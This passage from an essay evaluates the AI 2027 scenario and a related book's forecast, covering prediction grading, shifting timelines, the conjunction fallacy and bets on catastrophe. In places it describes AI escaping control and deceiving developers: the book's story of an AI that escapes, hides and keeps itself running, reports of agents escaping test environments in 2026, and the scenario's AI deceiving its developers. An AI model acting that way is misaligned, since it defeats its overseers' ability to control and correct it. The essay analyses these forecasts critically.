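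The book's story therefore includes both a sudden jump and danger before growth. In *AI 2027*, progress is rapid but visible, weaker versions make a great deal of money, and the public has plenty of reason for alarm. In a later scenario from the same team, growth comes first. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the US and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, with economic growth still "roughly doubling every year" before then. This scenario describes what the team wants to happen, and its order of events depends partly on policy.

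The weakest step in *AI 2027* is probably the speed of automated research, because it requires that the need for chips and experiments barely slows the AI down. The weakest step in the book is probably the AI's escape. AI agents did escape test environments in 2026, which makes that step easier to believe, but their developers or outside investigators found out. The book's story needs an AI that escapes, stays hidden for a long time and keeps itself running.

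### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Because the *AI 2027* scenario dates its events, its predictions can be checked. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the quantities the scenario predicted were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events it dates to September 2027 would happen around the end of 2028. The project was assessing its own predictions, but the result was mediocre.

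The average hid large differences. In replies published at Second Thoughts, the team explained that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the prediction, but the measured speed-up of programmers was far behind, mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping them. So a scenario can fall behind because its writers have changed how they measure current conditions.

By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This is one measure at one company, so it doesn't show that everything had caught up. The result is still fairly good for a forecast that many readers found absurd. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had worked on the project's timelines and expected slower progress, wrote a year after publication that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

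The authors' own dates have shifted. They say that when they published, 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. FutureSearch says their timelines lengthened during 2025 and then "snapped back". Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, report that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that makes human programmers dispensable moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. It is good to revise forecasts in light of new evidence, but dates that move by more than a year in a few months should be treated as very uncertain.

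The dates the scenario gives for its critical events have not yet arrived, so nothing up to the end of 2026 tests whether automated research will accelerate as sharply as the scenario requires, or whether an AI would then succeed in deceiving its developers.

### Why a good story seems likely

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the story has about an 11% chance of happening as written. Readers tend to find a story more likely as details are added, because each detail makes it easier to picture. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. It is a reason to distrust the feeling that a scenario is convincing, but the general outcome could still come about in many other ways.

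Writing a scenario step by step can also make its events come too soon. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step in *AI 2027* was its authors' best guess at what was most likely to happen next. Suppose a story has six steps, each of which most often takes two months but averages four because some delays are very long. If the writer always chooses the most likely duration, the story's events take 12 months, while the average path takes 24. This may partly explain why *AI 2027* showed faster progress in its first year than occurred, and why its authors' median dates were later than the story's.

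### Betting on the end of the world

People could show how confident they are in their forecasts by betting on them, but nobody can collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. For example, a sceptic might give a believer $1,000 today, which the believer repays with a premium in five years if AI has not killed everyone.

This bet works only for people with very high estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can promise to repay up to $2,000. Someone who thinks it is 10%, which is still alarming, can offer at most about $1,110, a return of roughly 2% a year. The sceptic could often do better with a savings account, and would also have to trust the believer to pay.

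Bets on growth, such as Moll's, avoid the problem of payment but do not test the claim that AI will become dangerous before growth accelerates. Bets on earlier milestones are more promising. For instance, Mowshowitz disagrees with *AI 2027* about whether a company will have a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and both sides would probably still be alive to settle the bet. But a judge would need to know what the company's unreleased models could do.
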